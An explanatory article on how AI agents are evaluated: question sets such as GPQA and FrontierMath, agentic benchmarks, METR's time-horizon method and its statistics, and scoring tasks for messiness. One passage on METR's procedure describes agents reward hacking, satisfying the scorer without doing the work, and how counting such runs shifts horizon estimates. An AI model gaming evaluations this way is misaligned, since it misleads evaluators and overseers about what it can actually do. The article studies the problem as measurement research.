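# Measuring AI agents on long, messy and unpredictable tasks

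## What question sets measure and what they leave out

Evaluators test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two main ways. A question set consists of self-contained questions. The model answers each one once, and a person or a program marks the answer against a known solution. An agentic benchmark gives the model a job to do in an environment, such as a computer full of files, a copy of a company's booking system or a game, and the score depends on the end result. Many of the best-known figures about AI come from question sets. Models now score near the top of several of them, and attention has moved towards agentic benchmarks, where a job can take many steps, things can break along the way and the instructions may leave something out.

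A language model only produces text. To act, it needs software, called a harness or scaffold, that turns the text into commands, carries them out and returns the results. A model running in a harness is an agent, which acts, reads the results and acts again. One attempt at one task is a run, and the sequence of actions and observations in it is the trajectory. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window, so on long runs the harness has to manage what happens when the window fills up. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the older method was to compress the work so far into a summary. OpenAI writes in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model, that each compression could lose the reason a fix had failed. A newer method keeps notes across windows and leaves the earlier text searchable. An agentic score therefore measures the model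 and harness together, and changing either can change the score.

### What an item looks like

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, consists of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other fields scored only 34% with more than half an hour per question and free use of the web, while experts in the field scored 65%. GPQA Diamond keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most of the non-experts got wrong. A sample item in Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of an open-source library of standard tests, gives two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the model must pick which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the two levels apart.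 Short lifetimes blur energy levels, here by a little under 10⁻⁶ electronvolts, so only the largest option, 10⁻⁴, works. The entire response must be one letter in a fixed format. The score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 25%.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects, collected from nearly 1,000 contributors. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest have a short exact answer. One question is how many paired tendons are supported by a small oval bone near a hummingbird's tail. Another is which syllables are closed in a verse of Psalm 104, given in Hebrew. A second language model compares each response with the answer key and accepts equivalent forms, such as a decimal in place of a fraction. Contributors could submit only questions that leading models of the time had failed. Reviewers then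 looked for questions that were precise, unambiguous and hard to look up, and the rules banned open-ended questions.

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a collection of 338 original mathematics problems, and the 43 hardest make up Tier 4. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. The model may write and run Python code, within a limit of a million tokens (units of text, usually a little shorter than a word). It submits a small Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number. A correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

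The International Mathematical Olympiad, by contrast, grades proofs rather than final answers. School students get three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day to solve them. In a famous problem from 1988, *a* and *b* are positive integers such that *ab* + 1 divides *a*² + *b*², and the contestant must prove that the quotient is a perfect square. The question already states the result, so contestants earn marks only for the argument. Human markers give each proof up to seven marks, with part marks for real progress. They can catch a lucky guess that a final-answer test would reward, but they have to read every proof. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that a companion collection of unsolved problems uses solutions a computer can check, so that evaluators can test many systems without people reading each proof.

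### Where the scores stand

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that one of its models had scored 35 of the 42 olympiad marks, enough for a gold medal. The September 2026 figures below come from OpenAI, which compared its own GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 from its competitor Anthropic. The last two rows are agentic benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests complex jobs at a computer's command line, and AutomationBench tests office workflows across simulated business software.

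| Test | Kind | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | question set | 96.0% | 93.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | question set | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | question set | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | agentic | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| AutomationBench | agentic | 41.4% | 31.4% |

It is tempting to read the drop from the top rows to the bottom ones as the gap between knowing and doing. The table can't support that. The makers of each test choose how hard it is, and Astra's 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a question set, is almost the same as its 57.9% on Terminal-Bench. (How closely the two kinds of score go together across many models is a statistical question of its own.)

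The GPQA Diamond figure looks solid. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests on published models, reports 96.3% for Astra in its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. LLM Reference's *GPQA*, which gathers results from elsewhere, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon first at 96.4% after an October run. One question is worth half a percentage point, so these scores are all the same result, about eight wrong answers or slightly fewer.

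FrontierMath scores need more careful interpretation. Epoch AI normally reports results on the private problems. Tier 4 has 41 of these, and a score of 97.6% matches 40 correct answers. As late as May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported a new high score of 23 out of 48, or 48%, but on an older version of the problems. In June, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, so part of the jump may come from these changes. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it. That access can't fully explain the high scores, since Anthropic's model reached 87.8% without it.

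Humanity's Last Exam is the one question set where models still have room to improve, though less than at its release, when GPT-4o scored 2.7% and the best model listed scored 13.4%. Scores vary a good deal with test conditions. OpenAI's table lists Claude Fable 5 at 63.8% with tools, while Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* listed the same model at 55.5% in August.

In November 2026 OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as a model for the hardest projects. The launch graphs cover nine tests, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and include none of the three question sets. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks the new Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 on HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial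 Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond and the full exam as legacy evaluations, and models use tools in six of the nine tests in the company's main index.

### Answering and acting

A question-set score is an average over separate answers. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th question, $y_i$ for its correct answer and $f(x_i)$ for the model's response. With $N$ questions, the score is

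$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\,[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The writers of the test fix every $x_i$ in advance. A wrong answer to question 12 costs one point, and question 13 is the same question it would have been anyway.

In an agentic test the writers fix the starting point and the rules by which the environment responds. At step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$, and the agent picks an action $a_t$ on the basis of its instructions and what it has seen so far. The action changes the state, and the new state settles what the agent observes next:

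$$s_{t+1}=E(s_t,a_t),\qquad o_{t+1}=O(s_{t+1})$$

Here $E$ stands for how the environment works and $O$ for the part of it that the agent can see. The score usually depends on the final state, such as whether a program now passes its tests or a database contains the right records. Two agents with the same task can soon face different problems, because each agent's actions change the situation it is working in. For example, if an agent deletes the wrong file at step 3, every later step takes place in a folder without that file.

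A rough calculation shows how much error recovery can matter. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any unrepaired error ruins the job. An agent that repairs none of its errors completes $0.99^{100}$ of its runs, or about 37%. A second agent makes errors just as often but notices and repairs nine out of ten, which cuts the chance of a ruinous error at each step to 0.1%, and it completes about 90%. Both agents would get the same score on a test that marked only first attempts at single steps. Real errors are not independent of each other and many do no lasting damage, so these numbers do not describe any actual system.

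Tools alone do not make a test agentic in the stricter sense used here. A model working on FrontierMath can run code for hundreds of thousands of tokens, which makes it an agent in the loose sense. But Epoch AI's Python tool keeps nothing between calls, and the code the model runs cannot change the problem, so a failed idea only uses up tokens.

### One analysis in two forms

An invented exam question makes the difference concrete:

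> A researcher measures the blood pressure of forty patients before a treatment and again twelve weeks later. The differences are roughly normally distributed. Which test shows whether the average has changed? (A) Independent-samples t-test. (B) Paired t-test. (C) Chi-squared test. (D) One-way analysis of variance.

The answer is B, because each patient supplies two linked measurements. A student who knows this needs ten seconds.

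At work, an analyst might receive the same study as a folder with two spreadsheets and a note from a colleague: "Can you check if the treatment worked? Leave out the ones who dropped out early." The dates in the file named "baseline" are twelve weeks later than those in the other file, so somebody has swapped the file names. Both files have forty rows, but one is sorted by patient number and the other by appointment. Six patients have no second reading.

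An agent that trusts the file names gets the direction of the effect backwards. One that pastes the two columns side by side matches most patients' readings with someone else's. The paired t-test still runs without an error message, and the average change comes out roughly right. But readings usually differ far more between people than within one person, and this extra variation can hide a real effect. Any chart or paragraph the agent then produces repeats the mistake. The patients with the six missing readings may have dropped out or just missed one appointment. If they left because the treatment was failing them, excluding them makes it look better than it is.

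Both versions require knowing what a paired t-test is for. The folder adds several things:

- The agent has to work out that this is a problem about paired data, with no list of four options to choose from.
- The inputs may be wrong, and only a check of the dates and patient numbers would reveal it.
- An early decision about how to join the files determines what every later figure means.
- Nothing announces a mistake, so the agent must go looking for its own.
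- "Dropped out early" has more than one reading. The agent can ask the colleague, or it can choose a reading and state which one it chose.
- Nobody has said what a finished answer looks like.

Evaluators have built tests with some of these features. AA-AnalystAgent, from Artificial Analysis, asks questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*). Most GPQA scores are based on a single answer to each question, which is a less strict standard, so the two percentages should not be compared directly.

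### What question sets do well

Question sets still work well for what they cover. They are quick to run. In December 2025 Inspect Evals put three models through GPQA Diamond in between two and seventy minutes each, while OpenAI estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes to do a single task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Scale Labs, part of one of the two organisations behind Humanity's Last Exam, calls that exam low-cost because a program can mark closed answers. Every model gets identical items, so results are comparable as long as the settings match. The marking is clear, but the answer key can be wrong. Epoch AI's June update dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. Question sets can also test reasoning as well as recall, since a problem that takes a mathematician days requires a long chain of reasoning in which the model has to spot its own wrong turns.

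A program can mark a question without dispute only if someone has already removed the ambiguity, so what makes question sets easy to mark also limits what they measure. The rules for Humanity's Last Exam required contributors to remove ambiguity from their questions. Phan and colleagues write that high accuracy on the exam "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities", since it consists of structured academic problems. An average over single answers can also hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found this even on very easy prompts. It did so using a question set, so a better way of counting answers can fix part of the problem.

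Testing three abilities requires an environment that changes or a colleague who has left something out, and counting a question set's results differently will not supply either. The first ability is sustained work, which means keeping to a goal over many steps until the job is done. The second is recovery, which means noticing that a tool, a file or one of the agent's own earlier steps has gone wrong, and fixing it. The third is handling ambiguity, which means working out what a person wanted from an unclear instruction and knowing when to ask. An agent can be very good at hard problems without being good at handling ambiguity. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to tell what the user wanted. He bases this impression partly on feedback from other users, which was mostly negative, and not on a controlled test.

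## Task length as a measure of sustained work

The best-known measure of sustained work uses the length of a task as a stand-in for its difficulty. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, times skilled people on a collection of tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then estimates each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent fails 50% of attempts. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, partly because models quickly reach the top of individual tests. A test that was hard for a 2019 model is of little use for measuring a 2025 model, but task length in minutes can be used to measure both.

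### How METR computes a time horizon

The original collection had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are short tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script (a file of commands) out of four file names. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take between 1 minute and 30 hours. The other seven are eight-hour machine-learning research tasks from a collection called RE-Bench. In a nine-minute task, the agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it has to infer the rules for converting data from one format to another from examples, and write a program that does the conversion. In one eight-hour task, it has to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without losing any of the tool's functions.

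METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If two people take 30 minutes and two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 75. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the time instead.

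Each agent then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original paper and six in METR's current procedure. A program scores the result, and METR converts every score into a success or a failure. If a task is scored on a sliding scale, the pass mark is roughly the score a competent person achieves.

The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

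Here $t$ is the time the task takes a skilled person. The S-shaped logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Software chooses the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the agent's results. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the logarithms are base 2, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure (failures per success) by $e^{\beta}$, which is about 1.8 when $\beta$ is 0.6.

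Exam designers use a similar curve in item response theory, a method for placing test takers and questions on one scale. They estimate a question's difficulty from the answers, so a question counts as hard if few people get it right. METR instead sets a task's difficulty beforehand, as the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. This lets METR express an agent's ability in minutes, but it assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount.

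That assumption fails over part of the range. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to be curved. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and was close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

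### The same horizon with different reliability

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. Its 80% horizon is five times shorter, within the range of four to six times that Kwa and colleagues found. Putting 80% and 12 minutes into the formula gives $\beta=\ln 4/\log_2 5\approx 0.60$, about the average slope on METR's tasks. The agent should then succeed at about 64% of 30-minute tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks.

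A different model starts from the idea that a long task is a chain of steps and that every one of them has to go right. If the chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of human-equivalent work, success decays exponentially, in the way that a radioactive material does:

$$P(\text{success})=2^{-t/h}$$

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model in which the horizon $h$ is a half-life, so an agent's chance of success halves with each additional $h$ of task length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* credits him with the point that success over many steps implies an exponential curve. An agent with a 60-minute half-life has an 80% horizon of $60\times\log_2 1.25$, or about 19 minutes.

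| Time the task takes a person | Logistic curve, β ≈ 0.6 | Constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | 99% |
| 12 minutes | 80% | 87% |
| 30 minutes | 64% | 71% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 36% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

Both columns describe an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. On eight-hour tasks, the logistic curve gives a success rate of about one in seven, and the half-life curve about one in 256. But the half-life curve gives the longer 99% horizon, about 52 seconds compared with about 17 seconds on the logistic curve. Someone deciding which tasks to give an agent therefore needs to know the shape of the curve as well as its midpoint.

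METR's data favour the flatter curve, at least as a description of the average over many tasks. The half-life curve is as steep near its midpoint as a logistic curve with a β of 0.96, well above the 0.6 that METR finds. A single half-life is also hard to reconcile with a result in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its estimates. OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded on every attempt at around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, and failed on every attempt at around another third. If every task had the same failure rate per minute, six attempts at one of these tasks would all end the same way less than a tenth of the time.

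So tasks of the same length differ a great deal in how hard they are for a given agent. This doesn't rule out a constant chance of failure within each task. If some tasks have a high rate and others a low one, their average is a flatter curve, much like the one METR observes. It does mean that "50%" describes a mixture of tasks the agent can nearly always do, tasks it can hardly ever do, and some in between. (How much results vary between attempts at one task needs its own measure.)

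### The trend

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). It rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR later estimated horizons of about three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

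Progress since 2023 looks faster than the long-run average, though how much faster depends on the tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) added tasks to its collection and moved to new testing software. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The models had not changed, so these shifts indicate how much a horizon estimate depends on the choice of tasks and test set-up.

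Errors in METR's human times affect the slope of the trend less than the individual horizons. If the human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time wouldn't change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people, however, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a person who gives up after three hours has shown that the task takes longer than three hours.

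This answers part of Witkin's complaint in *Against the METR graph* that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of people. If the sample were equally too fast or too slow on all tasks, the horizons would be distorted but the trend would not change. A bias that grows with task length would distort the trend too, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which would be one such bias.

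Longer time horizons partly reflect better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools. The time horizon combines these abilities in one number, so it can't be used to measure how much each has improved. Kwa and colleagues looked for changes in how models fail by reading a sample of failed runs by an older model, GPT-4, and a newer one, o1. In 12 of 31 runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The counts aren't directly comparable, because o1's failures came on harder tasks.

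### Measuring the newest models

To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. By 2026, METR was running short of the longer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the collection, and its estimated horizon of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours. When an agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, a horizon of 20 hours and one of 60 fit the results almost equally well. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the collection has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human completion times for the very long tasks are more often guesses.

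In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, at 16 hours or more. METR warned in the same update that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The figure is therefore best read as a lower bound, and it can't show whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the earlier trend or by how much.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about language models, disputes that the model had "broken" the chart. He points out that the collection runs out of sufficiently long tasks only if 50% success is enough. At 80%, it still has plenty. He is right that a 50% standard is a weak measure of reliability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the model's 80% horizon as four hours, far below 16.

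But the 80% horizon is a less independent check on the 50% horizon than it seems, because METR reads both from one fitted curve with two adjustable numbers. If a new model does much better than its predecessor on the longest tasks and equally well on the short ones, the curve flattens. This lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks, so the 80% horizon can fall even though the new model is no worse at anything. One of the original paper's main authors acknowledges this problem in a later note for METR and says that a more flexible curve would be better, given enough tasks to fit it.

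Cheating adds a source of error that more tasks would not remove. An agent may find a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review and score. How they score cheating can change the result a lot. A hypothetical agent might make 100 runs at eight-hour tasks, completing 40 honestly, cheating in 20 and failing 40. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 50% if the evaluators exclude the cheating runs. With a β of 0.6, these rates correspond to horizons of about 13, 5 and 8 hours.

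None of the three ways to score a cheating run is plainly right. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure assumes that the agent couldn't have done the task honestly, which nobody knows. Leaving it out assumes that the agent would have done as well on those attempts as on the rest, but agents may well cheat most where they are stuck. Anyone reporting a time horizon for a model that cheats often therefore needs to state which rule they used.

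METR published a new round of results on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original collection, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

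Longer tasks should ease the shortage of tasks hard enough to measure the strongest agents. But METR has to estimate how long such tasks would take a person, which is the $t$ in the formula. Open-ended tasks also need human judges, whereas a program could score the older ones.

### What the number does not mean

The hours in a 16-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not the time an agent can work unattended. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go. An agent could run for days without having a long horizon. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes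 sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

An agent's 50% time horizon doesn't mean that people can safely delegate any shorter task to it. The agent fails half of the tasks at the horizon, and METR's note says that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't necessarily halve the human effort, because an agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to sort out.

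The people METR timed were also new to the problem, and an employee who knows the project may need much less time. On a small set of METR's own code issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. At that rate, a task that METR counts as two hours long could take an experienced colleague well under half an hour. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents did worse on the ones with more of the 16 real-world complications on METR's list.

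Horizons also differ between kinds of work. In July 2025 METR applied the method to nine existing tests, using published scores and measured or estimated human completion times. Science questions, competition maths and programming gave horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, with doubling times of two to six months. On tests where an agent operates a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they were growing at a similar rate. On these figures, an agent with a 100-minute horizon in programming would have a horizon of only one to two and a half minutes on computer-use tasks. One possible reason is that the agents were bad at using a mouse. OSWorld, the paper that introduced one of the computer-use tests, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks.

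The size of this gap is uncertain. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores and had to assume the same β as for software, 0.6. The comparison also used models available by mid-2025, so it doesn't show how large the gap is now. It does show that a horizon has to be reported with its domain. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

The measure works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents, so in some domains it does not work at all. On a test of video understanding, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for clips under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but we can learn almost nothing about the model from this figure, because a question about a long video may need no more steps than a question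 about a short one. On GPQA Diamond, the science question set, the link between human time and model success faded as scores approached the top. METR leaves out results where doubling the length of a task raises the odds of failure by less than 28% (β below 0.25).

### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

With its present tasks, METR can't answer complaints about the 50% standard by raising it. Kwa and colleagues could not measure horizons confidently even at 95% success, and METR later estimated in a note that a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. That is more than the 228 tasks Fithian analysed across all lengths.

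It takes many tasks to show that an agent rarely fails. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 74% chance of completing 30 independent tasks without failing, and one that fails 3% of the time still has a 40% chance. A perfect result on 30 tasks therefore does little to distinguish them. With 300 tasks, the first agent's chance of a perfect result falls to about 5%, so a perfect result would be fairly strong evidence that an agent's true failure rate is below 1%.

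Running 30 tasks ten times each would give 300 results but would not solve the problem, because if the agent reliably fails one kind of task in a hundred, evaluators can find out only by including that kind of task. The tasks would also have to be very short. For the agent with a one-hour horizon in the example above, the 99% point is between 17 and 52 seconds, depending on the curve. METR says that such short tasks are harder to design and to get reliable human times for.

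The scoring has to be almost perfect as well. If 2% of the tasks are broken and mark correct work as wrong, even a flawless agent scores only 98%. The fitted curve then never reaches 99%, and every model's 99% horizon is zero. The same errors would hardly affect the 50% horizon. To measure a 99% horizon, evaluators would need to keep such errors far below 1%. The errors in FrontierMath show how hard that is, even for problems written by specialists.

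METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the one it has already measured, because the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same rate, every 207 and 204 days respectively. This match is weaker evidence than it appears. If the slope β stays about the same from one model to the next, the formula makes the 80% horizon a roughly fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two must grow at about the same rate. Rare failures could decline more slowly than ordinary ones, and a curve fitted mostly to ordinary failures would not show the difference.

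## Scoring tasks for messiness

A time horizon treats every one-hour task as equally hard, whether the hour is spent fixing a bug with a ready-made test or sorting out a double booking by phone. METR's researchers noticed that agents did badly on work like the double booking, which METR calls "messy". To find out how much messiness mattered, Kwa and colleagues wrote 16 yes-or-no questions about a task. Each yes adds a point, so the messiness score runs from 0 to 16. Two contractors and a researcher answered the questions for the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, leaving out tasks that take a person only seconds.

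### The 16 factors

METR chose complications that it expected to be common in real work and hard for agents. The table applies them to an invented office job, which is to arrange a one-day meeting for 20 people from four offices on a budget of £6,000 for the venue, lunch and train tickets.

| Kind | Factor | What counts as a yes | Meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Irreversible mistakes | An early mistake could permanently lower the result | Yes |
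| Mistakes | Hard to reset | The agent can't easily get back to the starting point | Yes |
| Mistakes | Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something that runs out | Yes |
| Surroundings | Changing environment | Things that matter change even if the agent does nothing | Yes |
| Surroundings | Unclear cause and effect | The agent can't easily tell which effects are its own doing | No |
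| Surroundings | Real-time coordination | The agent must work with others, or run several processes, in real time | Arguable |
| Surroundings | Opponents | Other agents or programs exploit weak play | No |
| Success | No check provided | The task gives the agent no way to check its answer along the way | Yes |
| Success | Unstated scoring | Hidden scoring criteria leave real doubt about what to do | Yes |
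| Success | Unstated requirements | Work can meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the scoring takes this into account | Yes |
| Success | Manual scoring | A program can't do all the scoring | Yes |
| The job | Real-life source | The task is a real job, or stands for one, and nobody has simplified it | Yes |
| The job | Information seeking | The agent must find out things it couldn't know beforehand | Yes |
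| The job | Novel situation | An unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty | No |
| The job | Self-modification | The agent must change part of itself or build itself a tool | No |
| The job | Self-improvement | The agent must make itself permanently better at many kinds of task | No |

Some of the definitions are stricter than their names suggest. For irreversible mistakes, the raters imagine a fairly weak worker, better than only 20% of people with a background in the field and new to this task. The answer is yes if that worker has more than a 20% chance of doing lasting damage in the first half of the job. For the meeting, buying non-refundable train tickets before checking the director's diary would do it. Unstated scoring counts only if it makes the right course of action uncertain. A question about how many days there were in March 2022 doesn't qualify, however little it says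 about marking. The meeting does, because nobody has said whether a cheaper venue is worth a longer journey. (Instructions can also leave out facts that the agent needs, which is a separate problem.)

METR illustrates unstated requirements with a request to train a good small language model. An agent could reach the required accuracy with a model that takes a minute to produce each token, which nobody could use. Similarly, an agent choosing a venue could stay within budget but pick one that a colleague in a wheelchair can't enter. For unclear cause and effect, METR describes an agent tuning a computer network that sometimes slows down on its own. After a slowdown, the agent has to work out whether its last change caused it.

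The meeting scores 10, or 11 if waiting for 20 people to answer their email counts as real-time coordination. METR's tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

The low messiness scores follow from how METR built the tasks. A program could grade all of them, and none involved other autonomous agents. The environments mostly changed only when the agent acted. Very few tasks penalized a single mistake, partly because that would have made it more expensive to time people on them.

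### Lower success, similar progress

To separate messiness from length, METR first used the time-horizon curve to predict the success rate on each task from its length. It then subtracted this prediction from the actual rate and compared the difference with the task's messiness score $m$:

$$s_{\text{actual}}-s_{\text{predicted}}\approx a-0.081\,m$$

Each extra point of messiness therefore went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. If two tasks both take an hour and one scores 2 and the other 6, the line puts the second about 32 points below the first. The R² was 0.25, which means that messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length had left unexplained. (Elsewhere the paper defines the same difference as a fraction of the predicted rate. On that definition, an extra point would cost only 4 percentage points on a task with a predicted rate of 50%.)

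The line can't be extended to much messier work. The meeting's score of 10 is almost seven points above METR's average, so extending the line would lower an agent's predicted success rate by 55 percentage points. An agent expected to complete half of all jobs of that length would then have a predicted success rate of about −5%. Kwa and colleagues call the line a rough approximation, and it covers only scores from 0 to 8.

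METR divided the tasks into a messier and a tidier group, and agents improved by about the same amount on both. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in each group between January 2023 and May 2025. Agents did worse on the messier group throughout, but their progress on it showed no sign of a plateau.

The lower level matters most to anyone who wants to use an agent now, because a horizon measured on tidy tasks will overstate what the agent can do with messy ones. The trend matters more to a forecaster, because a constant handicap delays progress much less than slower growth does. Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons doubled every 218 days, they would reach a month of working time about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the starting horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while doubling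 the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

The evidence that agents improve equally fast on messier and less messy tasks is weaker than the evidence that they perform worse on the messier ones. The data on improvement cover little more than two years, because models from before 2023 scored zero on all these tasks. The messier tasks were also only mildly messy. METR later acknowledged that its data are too sparse for some analyses of task subsets.

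Equal gains in percentage points don't necessarily mean equal growth in horizons either. Suppose that success on tidy tasks rises from 50% to 90%, and success on messy tasks from 20% to 60%. The odds of success then grow ninefold on the tidy tasks and sixfold on the messy ones. With the average slope on METR's tasks, the horizon would double about 3.7 times for tidy tasks and 3.0 times for messy ones. A widening gap in horizons could therefore look like equal progress on a chart of success rates.

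### Messy for people and messy for models

Kwa and colleagues also tried making one task messier on purpose. In the original task, the agent looks through folders of documents for a fact, such as how many tasks the best agent completed "according to the AR report". For the messier version, they replaced the folder names with random numbers and gave the files names such as "final" and "my_file". They also rewrote the prompt to ask for the answer from one of the resources in the folder, without mentioning the report.

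People took 53 minutes on the messier version, compared with 24 on the original. On an average time-horizon curve, that increase would cut o1's success rate from 34% to about 21%, but the rate rose to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document was named "ARA report", and guessed. In the messier version, without that clue, it searched more widely and found the document more often.

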